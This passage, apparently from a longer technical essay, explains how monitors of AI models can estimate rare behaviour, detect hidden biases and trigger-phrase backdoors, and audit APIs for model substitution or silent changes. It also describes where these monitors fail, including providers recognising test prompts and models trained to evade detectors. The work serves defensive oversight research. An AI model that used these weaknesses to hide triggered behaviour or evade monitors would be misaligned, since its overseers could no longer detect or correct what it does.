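A surrogate has no information about a tendency that only the target learned in training. Suppose a company's purchasing assistant has learned to recommend Acme in 95 per cent of its answers, although Acme is only one of ten equally suitable suppliers. The surrogate assigns each of the ten names a probability of 0.1, so every recommendation has a surprise of 2.3 nats. An unbiased assistant would get the same scores. No threshold on the surrogate's likelihood can separate the two assistants, however many answers the monitor scores.

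An unusual output raises the surprise, but it may not stand out. For example, a target might write an insecure line of code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. If the surrogate gives the key token in that line a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6 nats. In the three-token example, the total surprise of a 200-token text has a standard deviation of 5.2 nats under Q, so an increase of this size could easily be chance. The token would add the same amount if the target had written the line only once by mistake, so the score can't show that the target writes it whenever the phrase appears.

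The closest published measurement comes from Yu and colleagues' tests of fine-tuned models. On medical answers, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.91 for the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.74 for WizardMath, a version trained for mathematics. Training on one subject thus made text on another harder to recognise. However, the test measured detection of machine-written text, and nobody had given WizardMath a hidden habit for the surrogate to miss.

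A model can also be deliberately trained to write text that such scores no longer flag, as Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) report in a paper that *DALD* cites.

A monitor has to look at many answers together to find a habit like the supplier bias. If it prompts the purchasing assistant for a recommendation 20 times, an assistant that chose evenly among ten suppliers would name Acme about twice, while the biased one would name it about 19 times. To find the insecure code, the monitor would also have to include the trigger phrase in its prompts, and there may be no way to learn what that phrase is.

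## When does sampling the target tell a monitor more than a surrogate can?

A monitor that can send its own prompts to the target can count how often a behaviour occurs, and can compare current answers with earlier ones to see whether the model has changed. Sampling is better than a surrogate for both, because a surrogate's likelihood can't show how often the target produces a behaviour. A surrogate is more useful for judging one text from an unknown source, or one action in a deployment whose inputs the monitor can't reproduce.

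### Counting events

Twenty queries were enough to expose the biased purchasing assistant because it named Acme almost every time. Rarer behaviour takes more queries to detect. If the target does something with probability *p* on each query, the probability that it never does so in *n* independent queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a monitor that sees no event in *n* queries can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at that confidence takes about 30,000 queries.

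The queries can be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4.1 at $12 per million output tokens, so 30,000 answers of 500 tokens would cost about $180. But the answers also have to be judged, and if an automatic judge catches only half of the real cases, the limit doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

Measuring a rate takes more queries than ruling one out. To get within about 10 per cent of the true value, the monitor needs to see about 100 events, which takes about a million queries if the rate is 1 in 10,000. If the rate is far below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries, the count is almost always zero, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a monitor can't use a zero count to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. But Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis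 of Large Language Models*, expect events that never occurred during development to become prominent in deployment because of the number of requests. At a million requests a day, for example, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 events a day.

The 3/*n* limit applies only to prompts like the ones the monitor sent, and it assumes that each query uses a new prompt. Suppose the monitor instead uses its 30,000 queries to send 300 prompts 100 times each. If the behaviour occurs on only 1 prompt in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 triggers it, however often the monitor repeats them.

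Repeating a prompt can also reveal behaviour that a single answer would usually miss. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a prompt's "elicitation probability" as the share of sampled answers that show the behaviour. For many prompts this value is small but not zero. The paper studies how the largest values grow as the number of prompts rises, and extrapolates the trend to the number of prompts in a deployment. This can forecast rates too low to measure by counting answers, but it depends on the trend continuing.

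### Why samples from a surrogate can't supply the rate

Sampling from a surrogate would seem to be a way to save queries, since a local model costs little to run. Importance sampling is the standard method for estimating a rate under one distribution with samples from another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to harmful answers. A second model Q writes the answers, and the estimate of the target's rate is:

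rate ≈ average of *h*(*x*) × P(*x*) / Q(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q corrects for differences in how often Q and the target produce each answer. Q must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the target can.

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file in 1 run out of 10,000, and a surrogate does so in 1 run out of 100. In 10,000 runs, the surrogate produces about 100 deletions. If each is a hundredth as likely under the target as under the surrogate (P/Q = 0.01), the estimate is 100 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. Running the target 10,000 times would produce only one deletion on average, so the monitor would get a much less reliable estimate.

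However, the monitor doesn't know that the ratio is 0.01, because it can't read P. The surrogate would produce the same 100 deletions whether the target deleted files in half of its runs or never. Replacing P with a fitted surrogate's probabilities would give the fitted surrogate's rate instead of the target's. The log-probabilities that some interfaces return for the target's own answers don't help either, because the formula requires the target's probability for an answer that the surrogate wrote.

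Even a developer who can read P may find a general surrogate inefficient. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, in a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate takes about exp(KL(P‖Q)) samples. In the three-token example, where KL(P‖Q) is 0.085 nats per token, that is about 5,000 samples for texts of 100 tokens and 25 million for texts of 200. A model built to produce the harmful behaviour can need far fewer samples, but the developer still needs P to reweight its answers.

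### Letting a surrogate choose what to test

Importance sampling works for a closed target if the monitor applies it to prompts instead of answers. The monitor chooses the prompts, so it can compare how often it sent each kind with how often that kind occurs in the mix of interest.

Suppose 1 per cent of customers' requests are about disputed refunds, and a surrogate's scores suggest that the target handles these badly. The monitor spends 5,000 queries on disputes and 5,000 on everything else. It finds 50 failures among the disputes, a rate of 1 per cent, and none elsewhere. Since disputes make up 1 per cent of requests, they contribute 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 failure per 10,000 requests overall.

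That figure is fairly precise for the disputes, but the main uncertainty is now in the other 99 per cent of requests. With no failures in 5,000 queries, their failure rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. The surrogate's suggestion helped the monitor find failures quickly but didn't help rule them out among the requests the monitor sampled less. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

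Adaptive sampling can take far fewer queries than uniform sampling when failures are concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) starts with a small number of answers and repeatedly shifts its sampling towards prompts on which the model fails. It reports relative standard errors of about 1 per cent for models with error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. Uniform sampling would take 10 to 100 million queries to be as precise.

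Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a surrogate to define the prompts themselves. Their method, RARETRAP, works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector and map it to several points in the surrogate's embedding space, where each token has a position. The tokens nearest to these points form the prompt.
2. Send the prompt to the target and measure how severe the answer is, for example by its length if the concern is runaway output.
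3. Keep the prompts with the most severe answers, make small random changes to their vectors, and keep the new prompts whose answers are still at least that severe.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until enough answers reach the level of interest, then multiply the shares that passed each stage.

If a tenth of the prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the second, and 40 per cent of those reach the target level, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.4 per cent. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 queries in tests on ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Plain counting with no events in 200 queries would only show that the rate was below 1.5 per cent.

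The target supplies every answer in this method, so the probability is the target's own. But it is a probability over token strings that few customers would type, and it varied substantially with the choice of surrogate. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

A surrogate can also reduce the number of answers that people have to check. Suppose it predicts an error rate of 4 per cent across 100,000 logged answers. People check 500 of them at random and find that 7 per cent are wrong, where the surrogate had predicted 4.5 per cent for the same 500. The corrected estimate is 4 + (7 − 4.5), or 6.5 per cent. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) gives a general form of this correction, in which the estimate from one checked answer is:

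average prediction + (true label − prediction) / *r*

Here *r* is how likely that answer was to be picked, relative to picking uniformly, so people can check suspicious answers more often without biasing the result. The paper combines the estimates in a test that remains valid if they look at the result after every label and stop once it is clear.

A poor surrogate makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the checked answers correct the surrogate's errors. If a surrogate's predictions have a correlation of 0.39 with the target's actual errors, as GPT-4's correctness does with Llama 2 70B's, even the best use of them saves only about 15 per cent of the checks.

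### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

Some monitors instead want to know whether an interface is serving the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test that needs only text. The monitor sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted reference, such as a local copy of an open model, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

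Their preferred measure of similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference answers are "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down", and the interface's are "a cat sat still" and "a cat lay still". Answers in the same set match at 3 positions, while answers from different sets match at 1.5 on average. The distance is the similarity within the first set, plus that within the second, minus twice the similarity between them:

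3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3

The monitor shuffles the four answers into new pairs and recalculates the distance to see what chance would produce. The other two pairings give distances of 0 and −3. The real split has the largest distance, but with only three possible splits, that would happen a third of the time by chance. Real tests use many more answers and about 1,000 shuffles or simulated samples.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 answers each, up to 50 tokens long. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77 per cent against compressed and watermarked models. Its power was low against copies that stored weights in 16 bits instead of 32. The test nearly always detected when the provider had swapped in a different model, though its power was only about 75 per cent for some pairs of Llama models.

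They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by as much as a different model would have.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later reported less encouraging results for compressed models. The same kind of test had less than 20 per cent power against 8-bit copies of smaller models. A provider could also hide a substitution by mixing models. When the compressed copy of a larger model wrote only 20 per cent of the answers, power fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the false-positive rate. Trained text classifiers did no better than guessing on compressed models, even with 10,000 training texts from each version.

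*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines sampling with the kind of score that text detectors use. The surrogate is a local copy of the model the provider claims to serve. For each of 100 prompts, the monitor collects one answer from the interface and 100 from the local copy, then scores each answer by the average log rank of its tokens under the copy. If the interface's answer scores above 73 of the local ones, its rank is 0.73. If the two models are the same, these ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test checks whether they are.

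Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over providers that rerouted anything from none to all of their queries:

| Hidden change | Rank test | Token-matching test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copies of three models | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit copies of the same models | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Added jailbreak instructions | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Both tests could therefore detect hidden instructions that changed the model's behaviour, but mostly missed 8-bit compression. Gao and colleagues had better results on compressed models, perhaps because they used more answers from the interface (250 instead of 100), longer answers and a higher temperature.

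The rank test needs the claimed model's weights, so it doesn't work for a closed model. The weekly comparison of scores from the last section works for closed models, even with an unrelated surrogate. It scores old and new answers by the same rule, so a mismatch between surrogate and target can't by itself cause a false alarm, though it can make the test less sensitive to some changes.

A trusted interface can also serve as the reference for a closed model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared official interfaces with "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed their main test, a fingerprinting method that matches answers to a database of known models. On endpoints whose models were known, fingerprinting had a false-positive rate of 3 per cent and missed 5 per cent of substitutions,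 compared with 4.7 per cent and 18.7 per cent for the token-matching test.

Passing an identity test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint on all three services that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined closely, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent on those services and 84 per cent on Google's own interface. A monitor that relies on the model's medical answers therefore has to test it on medical questions.

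### Watching an interface for changes

Repeating a full two-sample test every hour to catch updates is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found that one output token is enough if the interface returns log-probabilities. They send the prompt "x", request a single token, and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Because these vary slightly between identical requests, the method averages them over ten requests and uses a permutation test to check whether the averages have changed.

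They compared this with two other methods on 290 altered copies of five open models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. AUROC here is the chance that an altered copy shows a larger difference than an unaltered one:

| Method | Data from each version | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 1,000 short answers | 0.878 | $332 |
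| Token-matching test | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 single tokens | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs cover one answer per prompt each hour, so collecting the data for a test takes ten hours. In over four months of tracking 189 endpoints, the log-probability method found 37 suspected changes, nearly all to open models. None has a confirmed cause, since the providers that replied declined to give details.

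Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. They therefore developed B3IT, a method that uses only text. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

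At temperature T, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference in their logits divided by T. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small update raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens now almost always produces one.

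To find border inputs, the monitor sends many short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers vary. It samples five of these 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every check. It uses several prompts because one with two equally likely tokens gives the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, even if the model hasn't changed. All five would do so in only about one in 1,000 checks.

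B3IT had an AUROC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, while the token-matching test reached 0.61 at the same cost. Log-probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year if it also ran a complete test every hour, so B3IT, which uses only text, costs only about $0.80 a year more.

On live services, B3IT found 8 lasting changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one. B3IT couldn't monitor two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token of output wasn't visible. The same obstacle may affect OpenAI's current reasoning models.

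These methods are so sensitive that harmless changes, such as new hardware, will cause many of their alarms. Their best use is to decide when to run slower tests of the behaviour that matters. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove which model is running. In their test it reduced throughput by less than 3 per cent under heavy load, but the provider has to agree to install it.

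### Single texts and inputs that the monitor can't reproduce

A surrogate can score a single essay of unknown origin, even though there is nothing to count and no second sample to compare it with. If a teacher knows the question and suspects a particular chatbot, sampling can make that score easier to interpret. The teacher could ask the chatbot the question 100 times, score the answers with the same surrogate, and see where the essay's score falls among theirs. A score outside their range would be evidence that the chatbot didn't write the essay from that prompt. A score in the middle wouldn't prove that it did, since a student's essay could score the same.

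Sampling also fails when the monitor can't recreate what the target reads in use, such as a coding agent's private files and hidden instructions. If an outside monitor queried the agent 30,000 times and it never deleted a file, the monitor could put the rate of deletions below 1 in 10,000 for the test prompts, but the rate on real projects could be far higher.

Even replaying real traffic gives only moderately accurate forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that has a new model answer real conversations from an earlier deployment. The method estimated misbehaviour rates more accurately than deliberately difficult prompts did in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. In 11 of 20 categories, it was more accurate than assuming that the old model's rate would continue, but it was no more accurate on average. An outside monitor usually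 has no such traffic to replay.

If the operator shares the agent's logs, a surrogate can score each action in the context where it occurred, and people can check a sample to estimate the error rate. The surrogate can also score an action before it runs. Counting errors can't do this, because knowing that 1 command in 10,000 deletes the wrong file doesn't show whether to stop the next one.
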